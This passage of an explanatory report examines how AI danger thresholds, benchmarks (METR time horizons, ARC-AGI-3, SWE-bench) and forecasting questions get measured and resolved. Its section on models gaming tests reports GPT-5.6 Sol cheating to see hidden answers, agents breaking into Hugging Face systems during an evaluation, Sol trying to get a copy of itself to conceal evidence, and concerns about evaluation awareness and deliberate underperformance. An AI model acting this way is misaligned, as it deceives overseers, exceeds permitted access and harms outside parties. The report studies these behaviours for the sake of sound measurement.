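Anthropic's policy sets similar conditions. If the danger from the industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by comparing its risks with those of other developers, it must report what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. This is fairly close to the early escape clause that Painter described, although Anthropic would not have to halt first.

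### A threshold that did restrict access

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can apply a threshold to itself even when doing so restricts what it can release. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that day. The version that OpenAI began to release two days later refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

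Both OpenAI and Anthropic assessed their own models, so self-assessment alone can't explain why the two thresholds had such different effects. Hacking ability is easier to establish than a doubled pace of research, because testers can give a model a protected system and see whether it breaks in. They don't have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. OpenAI also acted when it could no longer rule out the dangerous level, and a company has less to gain from an inconclusive test when its policy treats doubt as a reason for caution.

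OpenAI also had an easier remedy, because it could block one class of requests and still sell Astra's other abilities. The danger from automated research comes from a company's own staff using its best models, so blocking customers would do little to reduce it. An equally firm response would require Anthropic to limit how its researchers use Claude, which would slow the work its position in the industry depends on. OpenAI accepted some slowdown of this kind in August, when, according to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

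## METR's time horizon, ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench: scoring rules and test sets that changed

Anthropic never settled which test would decide its research threshold. Even when a company names a test in advance, testers still have to choose how to count cheating, which software to run the model in and what to do about faulty questions. In 2026 such choices changed the results of several of the best-known tests of AI models, in one case by a factor of more than 20.

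### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each model 228 software tasks, the shortest of which take a person a few seconds. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR hired programmers to find out how long people need. A program then takes the model's successes and failures and fits a curve of the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

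chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR measures difficulty in hours of human work, whereas the index estimates it from models' scores.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours at a 50% success rate, and b is 0.7. Its chance of success is 89% on a one-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is therefore only about 2 hours, so a threshold has to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

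In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers warned that people overstate the precision of the results. The hours in a time horizon describe how long the task would take a person, and he added that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for 8 hours.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

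Suppose a safety policy required stricter protections for any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more. The verdict on Sol would depend on how METR counted the cheating:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | above |

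The estimates differ so much because Sol cheated on long tasks, where METR has little other data. For example, a hypothetical model cheats in five of ten attempts at such tasks, succeeds in two of the others and fails in three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if testers discard the attempts with cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure, so it didn't choose the rule to suit the result. But it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

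Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much useful work a model can do, but less sense for a regulator, because breaking into a test environment takes some of the skills that make a model dangerous. The rule also gives a model a lower score the more it cheats, so a developer that did nothing to curb cheating could find its model further from a danger threshold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol, at 11.3 hours, looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

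Discarding the attempts also affects the result, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Under any of these rules, someone has to decide what counts as cheating. METR believes its own prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

### A threshold longer than any task

According to Lee, the hardest tasks in METR's collection take people about 30 hours, so any verdict at 40 hours relies on extrapolating beyond the data. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the technology site The Decoder, and METR regards measurements in that range as unreliable. The human times are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the rest.

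Because there are so few long tasks, adding or removing one might change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, Joel Becker of METR told Lee. METR could add longer tasks, but it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it.

An estimate can also change while the tasks and the model stay the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. A model that METR had put at 45 hours could have dropped to 36 and no longer needed the stricter protections. Lee gives METR's published estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours. This is 17% less than Becker's figure,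 probably because of the correction.

METR was right to fix the mistake, but a company that had already acted on the old number would need to know whether the new one applied to its past decisions. A rule can settle that before anyone finds an error.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how few moves a model needs:

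score for a level = (moves a typical person needs ÷ moves the model needs)²

A model that takes 20 moves where a person takes 10 gets 25% for the level rather than 50%, because the formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves. The foundation changed this formula soon after release. The Decoder reported that at launch a model could earn at most 100% for a level. The April version gives some extra credit for using fewer moves than the human figure, so a model can make up for an inefficient level with an efficient one in the same game.

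A larger difference comes from the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory during a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the April paper on the test, argued that the official score should measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who build software around it. A harness from Duke University had raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore promised to use no harness for official scores and to give every model the same short prompt.

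OpenAI objected to the official set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

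François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that companies should not use harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but could use general settings available to every customer. Companies would then use different settings, which he thought acceptable if testers reported them and the cost.

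When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% on the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, so the memory features mattered more than the reasoning.

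ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. It settled on a common, minimal set-up in April, months before it tested Astra, but settled the status of the other harness much later. Although Chollet stated the principle in July, ARC Prize didn't announce its policy of reporting both scores until the post that gave Astra's results. Because it kept the old measure and labelled the new one, it can't have hidden an unwelcome result. But a rule that required action at "80% on ARC-AGI-3" would have been triggered or not depending on which of Astra's scores was used, and a forecasting question with that wording would have had the same problem.

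The higher score seems better for a rule about danger, because any customer can switch on the memory features. The standard score is better for ranking companies. Journalists often mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

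OpenAI could also choose among six levels of reasoning effort. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, ARC Prize's result for the highest level. OpenAI's published launch page gives 99.9%, the best of the six results, which came from a lower level. This looks like a very small case of choosing the metric afterwards. On the standard harness, the same choice would have been among scores ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%.

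An organisation might not follow even its own written testing policy. The policy on ARC Prize's website in November limited each run on the games used for official scores to $10,000 and mentioned no exceptions. Astra's runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. Enforcing the limit would have left Astra, the strongest model ARC Prize had ever tested, without an official score.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

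SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. It uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects and the fixes that programmers eventually wrote. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden automated tests. In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. It called this set SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it with almost every new model.

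By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score at 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers checked each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out.

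That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 84%, so by February the test had little room left to measure improvement. The audit may have missed the opposite fault, tests that accept bad fixes, because OpenAI examined only problems that its model tended to fail. Four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for METR (2026) and would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests.

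OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. It had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

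OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made by Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if a model passed every sound task, it would need to pass at least about 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones to score 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had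 already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

A developer that rejects a test deserves some suspicion, particularly when it does so in the week it releases a new model. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its method and counts, and Artificial Analysis had separately reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI says it uses such results for safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. If a threshold had relied on either test, one of the companies being tested would have chosen when it became unusable.

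### Repairing a test or leaving it alone

OpenAI gave up on both coding tests, whereas Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test. Epoch's June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43.

A flawed test may be worth leaving alone, because if every model faces the same faults, the ranking of models is still useful and a threshold keeps its meaning from year to year. Repairing the test can change a verdict even when the model stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a rule applies to models that score at least 70%, and 7 of the test's 50 problems are impossible. A model that solves 32 of the other 43 scores 64% and stays below the threshold. Once the test's owner removes the 7 bad problems, the same model scores 74% and the rule applies to it.

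The faults in SWE-bench Verified, though, affected some models more than others. A model that had seen the answers could pass tests that a model without them would fail, and OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. The longer a public test stays in use, the more of its answers new models will probably have seen, so scores would not have kept the same meaning even if the test had been left unchanged.

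Repairing a metric is usually better, provided that someone reruns older models, as when an index gains new tests. The rule-maker can then move the threshold so that those models get the same verdicts as before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the results of its original method available beside those from its larger set of tasks, so readers can see how much of a change came from the tasks. The larger set also made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

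The owner of a test should also say in advance what will count as an error and who will judge it, because people who start looking for errors after an unwelcome score will nearly always find some.

Models can still get close to the maximum score on a repaired test quickly. OpenAI reported on its September launch page that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it missed at most about one of the 43 problems. A regulator who had set a 90% threshold in June would have got a clear verdict, but could not have used the test to set a higher threshold.

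### When the model games the test

Any of this can happen without the developer intending it. A model that has learned to maximise its score instead of doing the task, which Kaplan worried about, may do the same in a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to see hidden answers are probably an example.

The habit can have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

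Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. A model with this ability could behave unusually well when tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment, but METR did not quantify how often this changed Sol's behaviour.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to report it. METR would worry more if later models showed much less, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI's incident reports described Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

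The same warning applies to Astra's results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, and Astra never did. OpenAI may well have corrected the behaviour, but a model that recognised the test could also score 0%, and a rule with a 5% maximum would pass the model in either case.

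Testers can look for evidence in what a model writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning, and METR praised the company for not training the model to make that reasoning look good, which would have encouraged it to conceal its intentions. A rule that depends on a behavioural test should probably require developers to give testers this access and to avoid such training.

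### Secret questions, new questions and outside testers

Keeping test games secret is the most direct protection against leaked answers. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private set exists because most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the games there. It requires developers not to keep the data, but admits that some may leak over time.

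A developer can also train on imitations of secret questions. The April paper on ARC-AGI-3 explains how a model could invent tasks in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its test, whether or not anyone intended it. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

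To detect leaks, ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private games, but it has been inconsistent about which games are harder. In its April paper, it described the private games as significantly harder, whereas in its November policy it described the public ones as harder. Sol's scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% officially, fit the April description. ARC Prize may have changed its description because it learned more about the difficulty of its games. But if models now do better on the semi-private set than they used to, a leak would also explain it, so a rule-maker would want to know what gap ARC Prize had expected before testing began.

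Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, and ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year. That may be too slow, since the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately and trained people grade. These would also avoid the faults of automated scoring, but OpenAI concedes that they take a lot of resources.

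Outside testers keep a company from grading itself, but they still depend on the company for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the review was meant to protect secrets, and says its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. A rule could require a developer to give up that right before testing starts, when neither side knows the score.

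## Forecasting questions and prediction markets with fixed resolution rules

Forecasters often have to choose a test years before anyone can run it. Before they predict, they need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question or market.

Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI will reach human level by the end of 2027, and another gives 20%. A common way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One will score 0.04 and the other 0.64, where lower is better. But without an agreed test for "human level", both can claim the 0.04. On a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, the loser also has money at stake in the definition.

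Criteria written in advance prevent most of these disputes. They also tie the question to the tests its author could think of at the time, and some of those tests will become less useful.

### The first "weakly general" AI

The forecasting website Metaculus opened one of its most popular AI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), in January 2020. About 1,800 people have made predictions. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. A single system has to:

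- pass for human reliably in a Turing test "of the type" used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding pronouns
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from around 2015–2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
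- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, with standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or a developer credibly states that it has one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

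*Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the writer Ethan Mollick repeated a claim that older models had already met the first three criteria, leaving only the Atari game. This claim seems too generous.

#### The Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a hidden person and a hidden program and has to say which is the person. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind. No program ever won its silver medal. In 2019 the organisers dropped the judges, and the contest then lapsed.

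The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the 2018 rules, the last to use judges. Four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. In 2008 and 2009, judges had only five minutes for both conversations. Metaculus's phrase "of the type" does not specify which year's rules apply.

The answer matters because models have done well in short tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes with a person and a program. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. The judges were students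 and people recruited online, but according to the forum post, an expert who can keep probing a weak point is much harder to fool. There seems to be no published test of a current model with expert judges and 25 minutes of questioning.

A four-judge contest is also a noisy measure. A program that nobody can tell from a person would fool each judge half the time, so it would fool at least two of the four in only 69% of contests. A poor program that fooled each judge a quarter of the time would still succeed in 26% of contests. Presumably that is why the program has to pass "reliably", but Metaculus does not say how many contests that takes.

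Passing the Turing test also requires a model to hide some of its abilities. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when it didn't use the persona. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models won by making the mistakes a person would make. A developer trying to build a more useful model has little reason to train it to make those mistakes.

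The lapsed Loebner Prize has already caused a problem for Metaculus, which resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (Metaculus, 2021) as "Ambiguous", leaving the forecasters without a score.

#### The pronouns and the exam

A Winograd question might ask what "it" refers to in the sentence "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too big". The answer is the jug, but it becomes the cupboard if "big" is changed to "small". Current models can very probably score above 90% on such questions, but the questions have been public for years, and models may have seen the answers in training. The claim that Mollick passed on credited GPT-3, released in 2020, without making clear whether it had met the 90% bar on a robust version of the test. Metaculus also abandoned a narrower question, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony), as ambiguous.

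The mathematics criterion has the opposite problem. The 75th percentile corresponded to 600 points out of 800 in 2016, and models that solve open research problems could surely reach that. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is a sensible guard against memorised answers. Read literally, though, it probably disqualifies nearly every model that could easily pass, because a model trained on much of the public web has almost certainly seen more than ten. Outsiders couldn't check whether a model was an exception, since most developers don't publish their training data.

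#### The Atari game

No current general-purpose model seems to have a published run of *Montezuma's Revenge* that meets all the conditions. The nearest evidence comes from *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. In September 2026 an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra play through it, as Tom's Hardware described in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game stayed paused while Astra computed its next move. The recordings last about 24 hours, or about two hours without the pauses.

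Either figure is well below 100 hours, but the run would still have broken Metaculus's conditions because the software gave Astra the character's position as well as screenshots. It is less clear whether pausing would also have broken them. Pausing removes most of the need for quick reactions, which a person playing an Atari game can't avoid, but "the equivalent of" 100 hours could be read as allowing it.

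The *Portal* run cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices, so money is probably not what keeps anyone from testing the Atari criterion. Other thresholds suffer because developers try too hard to influence the number, but developers have little to gain from testing this one, so nobody does. A question's author could fix that by naming an organisation to run the test every year and arranging the funding.

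### Why the predicted date moved later

The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 within a few years. That date passed without a resolution. In August 2025 the median was April 2027, and by July 2026 it had slipped 16 months to August 2028, although models had become much more capable.

Some delay in a predicted date is normal when the event hasn't happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening each month until it happens, and puts the median 20 months away, as Metaculus users did in August 2025. After 11 months without the event, the median is still 20 months away, so the predicted date has moved 11 months later without any bad news about AI. On this simple model, waiting alone explains about two-thirds of the delay.

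A second question on the site helps with the rest. Metaculus also asks about the first "general" AI, for which the criteria are harder and include a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine. Anthony's question page showed both medians in October 2025, and Metaculus showed newer ones in about October 2026:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
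| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| about October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the easier goal moved ten months later, while the date for the harder one moved eight months earlier. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress, or were only adjusting for the passage of time, they should have moved both dates later. This suggests that something about the easier question led forecasters to choose a later date. They may have concluded that nobody would run the missing tests, or that Metaculus would apply the old wording strictly.

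The evidence is inconclusive, because the two groups of forecasters may differ and some people rarely update their predictions. The weak question's median then moved almost a year earlier by about October 2026, with a quarter of the forecast probability before 23 September 2026. So forecasters don't seem to expect the wording to block a resolution for long. But anyone who read the earlier delay as a sign that AI was slowing down would have been misled.

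Metaculus publishes a single forecast for all four criteria combined, so nobody can tell how much of the delay comes from the Atari game and how much from the Turing test. A separate question for each criterion would show this, and would let three of them resolve even if nobody had tested the fourth yet.

### Markets settled by the Arena leaderboard

Prediction markets on "the best AI model" avoid stale tests by using a constantly changing ranking. On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* explains that only these anonymous votes count towards the official ranking.

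Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations do. The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes under the formula

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A 100-point lead raises a model's chance to 64%, but a 10-point lead raises it to only 51.4%. Distinguishing a 51.4% preference from a coin toss with reasonable confidence takes roughly 5,000 direct votes. A market on the best model can therefore be decided by a difference that no user would notice.

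Polymarket, a large prediction market, ran a contract of this kind for November 2025. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, it would pay out on the company whose model had "the highest arena score" at noon Eastern Time on 30 November. This rule is very easy to apply, but a much better model released that afternoon would not count.

#### One display setting and two markets

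Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* shows that Polymarket ran a second market on the same leaderboard at the same moment. The first market used the scores with "style control" off, and the second used them with it on. Style control statistically adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting, which can win votes without making the answer more useful.

Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points in the unadjusted ranking, but Arena estimates that A's longer answers and neater formatting are worth 30 points. With style control on, B leads by 10. The same votes would make A's company win one market and B's company win the other. Both results would be correct under each market's rules, and a trader who had read only the titles could easily have bet on the wrong company.

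The later market, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, has rules for more of what could go wrong. It breaks ties alphabetically, and if the leaderboard website is down, the market stays open until it returns. Metaculus had no similar rules for the Loebner Prize. If the leaderboard disappears for good, however, the market will use "another resolution source", which the rules do not name, and whoever picks it will know which company would win under each possible source.

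#### Testing many versions in private

Developers can also influence the ranking before a model is public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants can publish only the best one.

Some of the benefit is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each rating is typically 8 points, the highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average. This could change the winner in a market that a few points can decide. Arena can remove this part of the advantage by discarding the private votes and rating the released model on new ones.

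New votes do not help if people really do like some variants more than others. A developer could try a friendlier tone in one variant and longer answers in another, and release whichever wins the most votes. The released model's rating would accurately reflect voters' preferences, even if the model is no better at the work people want done. Private testing therefore allows both kinds of gaming, because the developer chooses among results it has already seen and learns how to optimise for the next vote.

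Arena replied that every developer can submit models, and that one developer testing more of them does not make the process unfair to the others. It also disputed the paper's statistical simulations. Submission may well be open to everyone, but a small company can't easily build 27 versions of a large model. Arena could answer most of the criticism by publishing how many variants each developer had tested. Sacra reports more than 300 private tests and more than 400 public models, and notes that Arena's business depends on customers believing the ranking is neutral.

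A market that pays out according to a public vote also gives some traders a reason to vote dishonestly, and this incentive grows with the money at stake. For a model with 10,000 votes and an even record, about 150 extra wins would add five points to its Arena score. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a trader would first have to recognise the model from its answers.

### Leaving the verdict to a panel

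A question can avoid both outdated tests and leaderboard tricks if people decide later whether the event has happened. One market on the play-money site Manifold was to resolve "yes" if weak AGI had arrived by the end of 2025 and industry experts agreed that it had. Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that one user refused to bet on those terms because industry experts "are biased". The rule did not name the experts or say how many had to agree, so the market's creator could have found experts to support either answer.

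*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median year of 2050. That is 20 years later than Metaculus's date for general AI, partly because the two definitions differ so much.

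A panel can still resolve the question if a contest closes or nobody tests an old video game, and panellists can take account of abilities that nobody had imagined in 2026. But forecasters now have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Panellists who predicted a late date also have a mild incentive to find the latest model unconvincing. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 90 of 200 panellists think AGI exists, replacing 20 doubters with 20 believers turns a 45% minority into a 55% majority without any change in AI.

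Much more money depended on the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in October 2025. OpenAI could previously declare on its own that it had reached AGI. Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, and some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, would end once it did. OpenAI therefore had a reason to favour an early verdict, and Microsoft a late one.

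A panel suits this kind of contract better than a list of benchmarks, because OpenAI could have trained its models for any benchmark on the list. However, the companies' announcement did not name the panellists or explain how they would define AGI. Both would be much easier to settle fairly before OpenAI has a model it wants to declare AGI. The companies could also have the panel assess a few existing models first, which would show how strict it is while little depends on the answer.

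A question can combine fixed criteria with a panel's judgment. For the question on general AI, Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. This gives them less freedom than a panel that decides whether AGI exists, and it lets a new contest replace one that has closed. They could still reject a test because they disliked its result, so they would do better to approve the design before the test begins.
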